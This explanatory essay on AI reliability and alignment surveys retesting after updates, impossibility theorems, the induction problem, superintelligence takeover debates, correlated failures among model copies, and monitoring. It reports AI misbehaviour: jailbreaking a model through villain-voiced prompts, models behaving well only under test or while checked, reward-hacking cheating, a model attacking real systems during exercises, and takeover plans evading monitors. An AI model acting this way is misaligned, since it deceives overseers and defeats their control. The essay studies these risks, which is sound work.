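Even a good specification supplies only part of what Byrnes's colleagues had. It describes the right behaviour, but doesn't let an engineer predict whether a model will follow it in a new situation. The law on school buses was clear, but Waymo's cars broke it after a software update. Byrnes still regards rigorous engineering as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and suspects that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions.

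### Old test results and new versions

A commenter who had worked on large computing services wrote that beyond about three nines (99.9 per cent reliability), each further nine requires far greater sacrifices than the last. These include leaving out features and making changes more slowly, which is awkward for companies that update their models often.

Pan and colleagues argue that a test result is evidence only about the exact configuration that was tested. If a developer changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it consults, somebody has to record the change and retest whatever it affects. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed, and tests run while the procedure was correct would not have revealed the problem.

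Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials, then passes 300 more after the developer updates it. The 300 trials alone show only that the new version fails less than one time in 100. The older trials count only if there is reason to think the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. Aircraft engineers can often give such a reason, because they separate critical software from the rest. Giving one for a neural network is much harder. In the experiment by He and colleagues, training on unrelated reasoning problems brought back some of the cheating that earlier training had removed.

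A new use can make old results misleading even if the model stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks typed into the chat much better than attacks contained in outside content, so a good record as a chatbot would have been weak evidence that it could safely read e-mail. The 3/n rule also assumes that a model behaves the same way in trials as in use, which may not be true of models that can tell when they are being tested.

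Retesting an AI model is cheap compared with retesting an aircraft or a workforce. A developer can rerun thousands of old trials on every new version, though a good score means less if the model has trained on similar trials. The developer can also extend use in stages, as aviation does. If one per cent of ten million daily requests goes to the new version, a day without a failure shows that it fails on fewer than about three requests in 100,000, provided somebody checks the replies and can recognise a failure.

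## Proofs that perfect alignment is impossible

Testing can show that an AI system's failures are rare, but not that they will never happen. Some researchers go further and claim that mathematics or logic rules out perfect alignment, however good training becomes.

Most of the impossibility proofs are about guarantees of perfect behaviour, not failure rates. A guarantee covers every possible input, so one bad input breaks it. A failure rate weights each input by how often it comes up. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible 20-word prompts. If a chatbot failed only on a trillion of them, and nobody ever typed one, it would not be guaranteed to behave perfectly, but its failure rate would be zero. The theorem on hallucination in calibrated models is an exception, because it sets a minimum failure rate.

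### A prompt for any bad behaviour

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that if training leaves any probability of a bad behaviour, some prompt can make that behaviour likely. Training on ratings never brings the probability to zero.

They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text. Imagine that a villain writes a small share α of all documents and a well-behaved author writes the rest. If P₋ is the probability that the villain writes a given text and P₊ the probability that the other author does, the model's probability is

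P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that the villain stays bad, with an average score of at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that the two authors remain distinguishable. When the villain has written the text s so far, the next sentence s′ must satisfy, on average,

ln( P₋(s′ given s) / P₊(s′ given s) ) > β

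With β at five, each new sentence is typically about 150 times as probable from the villain as from the other author.

The attack works because the model continues a text in the style of whoever seems to be writing it. The odds that the villain is writing start at α to 1 − α, and each villainous sentence in the prompt multiplies them by about 150. If they start at one to a million, they are about three to one after three sentences and nearly 500 to one after four. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, however small, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that the prompt needs only this many sentences:

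length = ( ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ) / β

The table gives the length, rounded up, for an ε of 0.1.

| Villain's initial share (α) | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| One in a million | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| One in a trillion | 32 | 7 | 2 |

With β at five, making the villain a million times rarer forces the attacker to write only three more sentences.

Nobody can isolate the badly behaved component of a real model, so the researchers trained a copy of Meta's Llama 2 to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. The ordinary version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to behave well, turned disagreeable after about three of them. Starting the prompt with an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a real model, though Llama 2 is old and disagreeableness is a mild fault.

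It also suggested that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour, since β was about five times as large in the trained model as in the raw one. If training cut α from one in 100 to one in 100 million and raised β from one to five, the prompt an attacker needs would shrink from nine sentences to five under the formula. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

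The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that one part of the model behaves badly after every prompt. A model that ignores its prompt might give a bad reply one time in a million, at random. The probability of a bad reply is then above zero, but no prompt can raise it. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because no part of it is always bad. Real models respond to their prompts, and people have made many of them misbehave by asking them to play a villain. But a model that learned to disregard such a request would also violate the assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that every possible model is vulnerable.

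It also does not set a minimum failure rate for ordinary use, where α can be as small as training can make it and few people write several sentences in a villain's voice. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies a different limit, the best score a model can reach while staying within a given distance of the original model. Having the model write several replies and a scorer pick the best comes close to this limit. Suppose a prompt draws a bad reply one per cent of the time, and a perfect scorer picks the best of four. All four are bad only once in 100 million attempts. If an attacker's prompt raises the chance of each bad reply to 99 per cent, all four are bad 96 per cent of the time. By Wolf and colleagues' formula, choosing among four replies lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only ln(4)/β, or about a quarter of a sentence when β is five.

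This proof does not cover a filter that can withhold all four replies. Filters may have their own limits, and *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) examines computational barriers to using them against harmful content. Wolf and colleagues point out that limiting the length of prompts would also help in theory, though users who want a model to read a long contract would object.

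### Programs that no checker can judge

Another family of proofs concerns checking a system before anyone uses it. Suppose a checker could read any program and always determine, in finite time, whether the program would ever open a certain safe. Someone could then take any program X and write a new program that runs X and then opens the safe. The new program would open the safe only if X finishes, so the checker could also determine whether X ever finishes.

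Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program X, whether X will eventually finish or run for ever. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that checks its own code and then does the opposite of the result. The second program would run for ever if the result was that it would finish, and stop at once if the result was that it would run for ever, so either result would be wrong. Because this problem, known as the halting problem, can't be solved for every program, the perfect safe-checker can't exist either.

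Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to any condition on a program's behaviour that some programs meet and others don't. Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply it to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that a program already exists to check whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. Even then, whether all of an AI system's outputs will pass the check is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can answer the question for every system.

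Even a straightforward program can be hard to certify as safe. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that checks each even number from four upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says no such number exists, is true. That was still an open question when he wrote in November. Nobody has found an exception below four billion billion, so the program would pass every practical test, but certifying it would require proving the conjecture.

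Watching such a program can prove only that it is unsafe, which happens if the safe opens. Pérez-Acle shows that for some rules there is no general way to confirm even a violation. If a program must eventually answer every customer, for example, a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow.

These results limit what a checker can know about an AI, but not how the AI behaves. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program's failure rate is zero whether or not anybody proves it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, an article from April 2026, goes further, using the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. The halting problem alone doesn't support that conclusion. A general-purpose computer can run programs that nobody can predict, but it can also run predictable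 ones, such as a program that prints the number seven and stops.

### Systems designed for proof

Since the theorem covers arbitrary programs, designers can avoid it by building only systems they can prove safe. Melo and colleagues recommend starting with components that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Some operating systems already do something similar with code that users want to add to the core of the system, accepting only what they can prove safe and rejecting some harmless code along with the dangerous code.

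The program that blocks oversized refunds gives this kind of guarantee, whatever the language model proposes. Melo and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI in general, by running the judge on every output and replacing whatever it rejects with a harmless reply. The guarantee is then only as reliable as the judge. A judge for refunds is easy to write, but Redwood Research's injury classifier, which played the same role, missed some injuries.

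A language model also differs from an arbitrary program in that each piece of text it produces takes a fixed amount of computation. In principle, someone could test every possible input. But an input of only 1,000 bits (about 125 letters) has about 10^301 possible values, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Agents bring back part of the original problem because they run a model in a loop that may never end. An earlier version of Melo and colleagues' work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), proposes a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. This limit makes the agent's behaviour checkable in principle but doesn't ensure that it is good.

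A time limit doesn't make checking quick either. If a program can run for an hour, a checker can run it in isolation for an hour and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than such a full run on every program. A program can spend part of its hour running the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. He built such a program for each of eight checkers. Only the checker that simulated the whole period was right, and one that simulated half of it was wrong every time.

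He also measured how much this matters for random programs, which nobody designed to cause trouble. About 1.6 per cent of the 2.2 million he generated were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each one for eight steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, and running it for 32 steps missed 0.2 per cent. A 128-step test missed none at any length. With about 35,000 unsafe programs in the sample, the 3/n rule puts that test's miss rate below about one in 12,000. Yet anyone could defeat it with a program that counts to 200 before opening the safe. Random programs are a poor model of what an AI system would write, so these rates don't carry over to AI-written programs, but they show that a check with no guarantee can fail very rarely when nobody is trying to beat it.

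### Evidence that fits honest and dishonest models alike

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, published an argument in the journal AI & Society that doesn't rely on theorems about computation, and summarised it in January 2025 in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything the model did before that date would fit both rules equally well. The date has passed without a takeover, but the argument works just as well with a later one.

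Arvan's premises are that researchers have only finite evidence, whether from a model's behaviour or its inner workings, and that a model can meet an unlimited number of situations. Infinitely many rules fit any finite body of evidence perfectly but lead to bad behaviour later. He concludes that nobody can reliably tell whether a model is aligned until it misbehaves, and that safety testing gives an illusion of progress.

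The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion also needs the assumption that if the evidence doesn't exclude bad rules, it gives no good reason to expect good behaviour. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and it applies to every prediction from past evidence. For example, all the bread anyone has eaten fits the rule that bread is nourishing until next Tuesday and poisonous afterwards.

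Arvan also thinks that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because the bad rules vastly outnumber the good ones. But a large number of possibilities can have a small total probability. Suppose somebody gives the honest rule a 90 per cent chance, betrayal next year 5 per cent, betrayal the year after 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. The list includes infinitely many betrayals, but their probabilities add up to only 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a pessimist could choose others, but counting the rules doesn't settle which numbers are right.

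Testers can also estimate a model's failure rate without knowing which rule it has learned. By the 3/n rule, a clean record on randomly chosen real requests puts an upper bound on the rate in that kind of use. The bound holds only while future requests resemble past ones. Arvan's argument is much stronger when they don't, and he points out that no safety test has shown how a language model behaves when it really has power over humanity. Starting to misbehave on gaining such power would also be less arbitrary than starting on a particular date, because a model with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it could get away with misbehaving.

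*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more limited, formal version of this point. It defines a hypothesis about a model's alignment as verifiable under a particular set of tests only if no other hypothesis predicts the same results. A different set of tests may therefore distinguish two hypotheses that the first set could not. Laboratory tests may never expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, but checking a random sample of its real work could. However, no sample of a model's current work can show what it would do with powers it has never had.

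### The same doubt about people

An employer has the same problem with a cashier. One whose till has balanced for years may be honest, or may be honest only until she is alone with €10,000. If this made alignment impossible, it would also make it impossible to trust anybody, yet employers do trust cashiers.

Arvan partly accepts the comparison. He writes that people can get "adequately aligned" behaviour from AI only the way they get it from one another, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct, deter bad conduct and correct those who misbehave. So he accepts that behaviour can be good enough without proof of anyone's inner rules. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite. A person who has always obeyed the police may have learned to obey them only until next year. If past experience is enough to justify trusting deterrence, it also gives some reason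 to trust training, though perhaps a weaker one.

Employers probably have weaker grounds for relying on a new model than on a person. They have thousands of years of experience with people, who share much the same needs and fears, while each new model may differ from the last in ways its developers don't know about. External controls may also work less well on AI. *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay, argues that people can trust one another without reading minds because they have roughly equal power, belong to a wider society and respond to feedback. It also lists cases where these conditions fail, such as authoritarian governments that suppress dissent and sociopaths who only appear to respond to social norms. A shop can dismiss a cashier who steals, and a company can withdraw an AI office agent's access to its payment system, but both remedies depend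 on the employer having more power than the cashier or the agent.

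## Very capable AI whose failures could not be undone

If an office agent overpays customers, a company can switch it off and ask for the money back. People might be unable to switch off an AI system much more capable than they are, or to undo the harm it did. Researchers worry most that such a system could kill people or permanently take control from them. Today's systems don't seem able to do this, so nobody can measure how often it would happen, but we can use simple arithmetic to work out how reliable a more powerful system would need to be.

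If each consequential decision carries an independent one in a million chance of irreversible disaster (six nines of reliability), the chance of at least one disaster in a million decisions is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Ten thousand copies of a system, each making one such decision a day, would make a million decisions in 100 days. Keeping the total risk over those 100 days to one per cent would require a failure rate of about one in 100 million (eight nines), and the total risk would keep rising with further decisions.

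Other assumptions give very different answers, even when the average chance of failure per decision stays at one in a million.

| Assumption | Chance of irreversible disaster in a million decisions |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent and nobody can reverse them | 63% |
| Failures are independent and people reverse nine in ten | 9.5% |
| Failures are independent and people reverse 999 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
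| There is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that causes an irreversible disaster once in 10,000 decisions, and otherwise no risk | 1% |

In the last row, nearly all the risk comes from uncertainty about whether the model has the flaw. If the flaw also showed up in harmless simulations, 30,000 trials without a failure would cut the chance that it exists from one per cent to about 0.05 per cent. If it showed up only in real use, the disaster would be the first evidence of it. Someone who thought there was a 90 per cent chance of the flaw would put the total risk at 90 per cent. People who disagree about the danger of superhuman AI mostly disagree about flaws of this kind and hardly at all about random slips.

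The figures in the rows where people reverse failures hold only if a failure leaves the means of reversing it intact. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives an example from space flight of a failure that did not. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) NASA could repair the software of its Viking 1 lander on Mars by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no further repairs. If one AI failure in 100 disabled the means of correction in this way, the 0.1 per cent in the table would rise to about 1.1 per cent.

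### Why good behaviour today might not last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, one of the book's online supplements, they say that skilled designers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error, and they reject some readers' impression that they demand perfection. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that he considered none of the difficulties impossible for human science, given a century and unlimited retries.

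They argue that good behaviour now does not imply a good outcome later, because an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice. Suppose two models each report their results honestly 95 per cent of the time. The first makes random slips, while the second is honest only in the 95 per cent of reports that people check. Once the work becomes too hard for anyone to check, the first model may still be honest 95 per cent of the time, but the second may never be.

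Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a premise about generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. Present systems only occasionally encounter situations radically unlike their training. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would encounter them constantly, because greater ability brings new options. Similarly, people's tastes in food developed long before anyone could make ice cream, and nobody could easily have predicted ice cream from what people ate at the time.

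They also need to assume that the best solution to an optimisation problem tends to lie at an extreme. Suppose a planner divides 100 hectares between factories, housing and parks, and scores three points for each hectare of factories, two for housing and nothing for parks. The highest score comes from 100 hectares of factories. Giving parks one point per hectare changes nothing, because factories still score more. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an optimiser will often set anything its objective leaves out to an extreme value, which is bad if people care about it.

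If each extra hectare of factories were worth less than the one before, the planner would mix the uses, and even a small weight on parks would save some of them. Many people hope for something similar from a superintelligence that cares a little about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that most ways of caring a little would turn out badly. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for ever. They call caring in the right way a narrow target and think present methods are too crude to hit it.

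Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

### Following instructions instead of sharing values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the book's main argument shortly before he started a job at Anthropic. He accepts that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, it might create a future that people would find worthless. But he thinks developers should build AI systems that follow instructions and turn down any chance to deceive people, resist being switched off or seize power. Such a system could have quite alien motives and still be safe, as long as those motives led it to turn down the chances it actually got.

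Carlsmith draws a comparison with image recognition. A program can reliably recognise cats in new photographs even if it does so in a way that no person would. Searching for the most cat-like image possible is much harder, because the search will find any errors in how the program classifies cats. Carlsmith thinks that turning down a chance to seize power is more like recognising a cat, while reshaping the whole future is more like searching for the perfect one. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about what counts as a lie in some far-fetched case, but that is little reason to expect either of them to commit fraud. He says others have argued that human values are fragile under that kind of search, but he has not seen a similar argument about the willingness to accept correction.

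Carlsmith also describes how his approach could fail. An AI told to make money without breaking the law has a reason to look for loopholes, as Byrnes also warned. If the prohibition is too weak, the AI may override it when enough is at stake, and if it is too strong, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. He also worries a great deal that an AI might behave well in tests to get power later. He hopes that systems of intermediate ability will follow instructions about as well as today's chatbots, and that people can use them to find a safer way to build superintelligence. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he is alarmed by the idea of relying on a superintelligence with strange motives.

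Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, also prefers obedience over shared values. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" with a detailed specification, even when attackers write some of what the AI reads. Where the specification has gaps, the AI should do what ordinary people would consider reasonable. He does not want an AI to conclude that humanity would be better off under a benevolent AI dictator.

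This has a drawback, which Barak accepts. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. The AI Barak describes would not overrule its chain of command as Petrov did, so Barak suggests that some jobs may have to stay with people.

For high-stakes uses, Barak wants developers to be able to reach any number of nines by spending more on safety, though he says nobody knows how to do this yet. He notes that commercial aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold. At that pace, going from three nines to eight would take 125 years. AI can improve much faster. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, it gained roughly one nine in about five months, but it started from a poor level, and later nines may be much harder to gain.

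### How much weaker systems can teach

Yudkowsky and his critics agree that people can learn from weaker AI, but disagree about whether people can learn enough before anyone builds the first system that could defeat them. Yudkowsky compares the problem to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether he would steal a billion. He also cites Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but its ground tests did not reproduce those 11 months.

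In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith answers that people sometimes do succeed on the first try, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay on irretrievability, the alignment researcher Sam Marks writes that work on weaker systems could substantially change the chance of catastrophe. He sees the dispute as quantitative, and the essay doesn't settle it.

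Some of those quantities are measurable. OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, which suggests that much carries over from one model to the next. But Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 gave little warning that it would attack real systems during hacking exercises. If developers published such forecasts before every release, outsiders could see whether the errors grow with the size of the jump in ability. Carlsmith also suggests training a model to choose well among one set of options and then testing it on very different ones, though neither method can reproduce a real opportunity to take over the world.

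The sides also disagree about what goals AI systems will have. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have many drives, at least one of which it could always satisfy a little better by gaining more resources. Carlsmith replies that one such drive might not outweigh the others, especially if seizing power is difficult and likely to fail. When he wrote, he knew of no convincing case of an AI that had defied human control in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. Known misconduct mostly served the task or some recognisably human aim. Mythos 5's attacks fit that pattern, since it was trying to complete the exercise. This record is only mildly reassuring, because a model that was good at hiding its goals would produce the same one.

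### Whether others could hold it in check

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that slightly wrong values must lead to disaster. The usual examples of such disasters involve people writing down what matters and forgetting something, such as consciousness or variety. Someone describing a face in writing might forget the nostrils, but a model trained on photographs of faces would include them. She suspects that values learned from examples would likewise be much closer to what people actually value than a written list would be.

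Grace's main argument is that the world is already full of agents whose aims do not match humanity's, including companies, political movements and some very strange individuals. Social pressure, campaigns and laws that people keep adjusting hold them roughly in check. She finds this fairly alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that imperfectly aligned AI would make it worse. If AI doesn't take over suddenly, the outcome depends on whether people correct its errors faster than its influence grows.

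Suppose AI makes 5 per cent of society's important decisions, and each round of finding and correcting its faults takes six months. People will have about 13 rounds before AI makes half of the decisions if its share doubles every two years, but only one if it doubles every two months. Forecasts of how fast companies will hand over decisions, and records of how long faults take to correct, are therefore good evidence on Grace's question. Waymo installed its school bus correction across its fleet within two months of the first known violation, but violations continued for months afterwards.

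Barak also thinks humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence as long as aligned ones had far more resources, because what matters is an AI's power relative to other AIs. He compares this to North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs and might have ruled the world with them 200 years ago, but is poor and isolated today because other countries are much stronger.

One reader replied that some threats are too hard to stop even for a side with far more resources, and gave the example that nobody in 1825 could have deflected an asteroid. The same reader expects AI to produce a century's worth of new technology in five years, including several ways to kill almost everyone, and defenders would have to stop them all. If there were ten such technologies and defenders had an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each, they would stop all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.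 Barak answered that a large enough advantage should hold off a hostile AI, but that he was not promising safety. Yudkowsky objects that several superintelligences might make a deal that excluded people, and that nobody would get a second try if the plan failed.

There is little evidence on this point. Some comes from software security, where attackers and defenders both use AI to look for flaws and defenders can install a patch quickly. We can infer little from it about an engineered disease, which could spread while people were still making a vaccine.

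### Copies that check one another

A data centre could run thousands of copies of a superhuman AI, and engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Banks and courts do something similar with people when they require a second signature or allow an appeal. Suppose one copy in 1,000 would approve a disastrous action, and the action needs approval from three copies. If the copies err independently, all three will approve it only once in a billion times.

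A simple model of shared failure shows how fragile that figure is. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) assumes that copies all behave identically with probability ρ and independently otherwise. If each copy fails with probability ε, the chance that all three fail is

ρε + (1 − ρ)ε³

With ρ at 10 per cent and ε at one in 1,000, the result is about one in 10,000, or 100,000 times the figure for independent copies. Adding more copies shrinks only the second term, so the result stays at about one in 10,000. Majority votes also have a minimum failure rate that adding copies cannot lower. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) puts this minimum at 0.7 per cent for copies that each fail 5.5 per cent of the time and whose failures have a correlation of 0.12, and shows that other patterns of shared failure with the same correlation could raise it to as much as 3.1 per cent.

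Measured correlations are often much higher than that. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4 and 37.2 per cent of their missions. Both failed on 36.3 per cent, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Failures also clustered when the agents could not see each other's work, so one agent misleading the other cannot fully explain the pattern. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that three copies of a Claude model, all observing the same teammate, were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

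Combining different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have got those right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, redundancy will help least with the most capable models, where people will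 depend on it most.

These studies measured mistakes, and some overlap is natural because some questions are harder than others. None of them tested whether copies would join each other in seizing power. Whether they would depends on what triggers the bad behaviour. If each of a million copies has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong because of some oddity in its own task, about 1,000 will misbehave and 999,000 can help to stop them, which is roughly what Carlsmith hopes for. If the trigger is a real chance to seize power, all million may respond at once. Misconduct could also start in a few copies and spread, as cheating did among the agents in Vaid's experiments.

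How well monitoring works also depends on whether failures are independent. Barak thinks that detecting misconduct matters more than preventing it, because an attacker has to avoid notice every time. If a plan to seize power took 30 steps and a monitor had an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each one, the plan would go unnoticed only about 4 per cent of the time. But a monitor that shared the AI's blind spot might miss all 30 steps.

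*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment techniques. It compares seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, because several layers of protection add little if the same condition defeats them all. This is a reason to add different kinds of safeguard rather than more copies of the same one. Some nuclear reactors, for example, have a specially shaped floor that separates molten fuel into smaller, safer masses if every cooling system has failed. As an equivalent for AI, a reader of the post discussed next proposes that governments keep a record of every large computing centre and a plan for disconnecting it. This would work only if the AI still needed those centres and could not stop people from reaching them.

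### Depending on AI before it fails

An AI's failure can be hard to undo even if the AI never seizes power. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that societies tend to adopt a useful technology, come to depend on it and only then discover how it fails. Its examples are the Irish potato, Dutch dams and banks. The post expects people to rely on AI for medicine, electricity, the news and the development of further AI, with many of these systems relying on one another. It concludes that AI must be more reliable than any past technology has been, and that a good record so far is necessary but not sufficient.

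The potato is a good example because Irish farmers mostly grew one variety, the Lumper. They planted pieces of old potatoes, so their plants were nearly identical and shared the same weakness to blight. About a million people died in the famine that began in 1845. Many of them had little else to eat, so the crop's failure was far deadlier than it would have been in a country with a more varied diet.

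Dependence on an AI system can increase expected harm even as the system becomes more reliable. Suppose an insurer's AI breaks down once a year, and staff who still know the work need one day to recover. Ten years later it breaks down only once a decade, but the experienced staff have left and recovery takes 30 days. The expected loss has risen from one day a year to three. The rarity of the failures may even add to the loss, since nobody practises for them.

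The post's claim that a technique which mostly works "will surely fail" is too strong. It holds for a technique that fails in a situation that is bound to arise, but people can design for failures they expect, as the reactor floor shows. One reader points out that driverless cars have reached about six nines, so neural networks can become very reliable with enough work, though each driverless car failure kills at most a few people. Another reader asks which behaviour needs to be that reliable. An AI that runs a power grid might need only three nines for its demand forecasts if engineers could still run the grid by hand, and many more if they could not.

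Long before anything goes wrong, an organisation can test whether people keep that ability. A hospital that says its staff could manage without AI can switch the system off for a day, with extra staff on hand, and see whether patients still get the right medicines.
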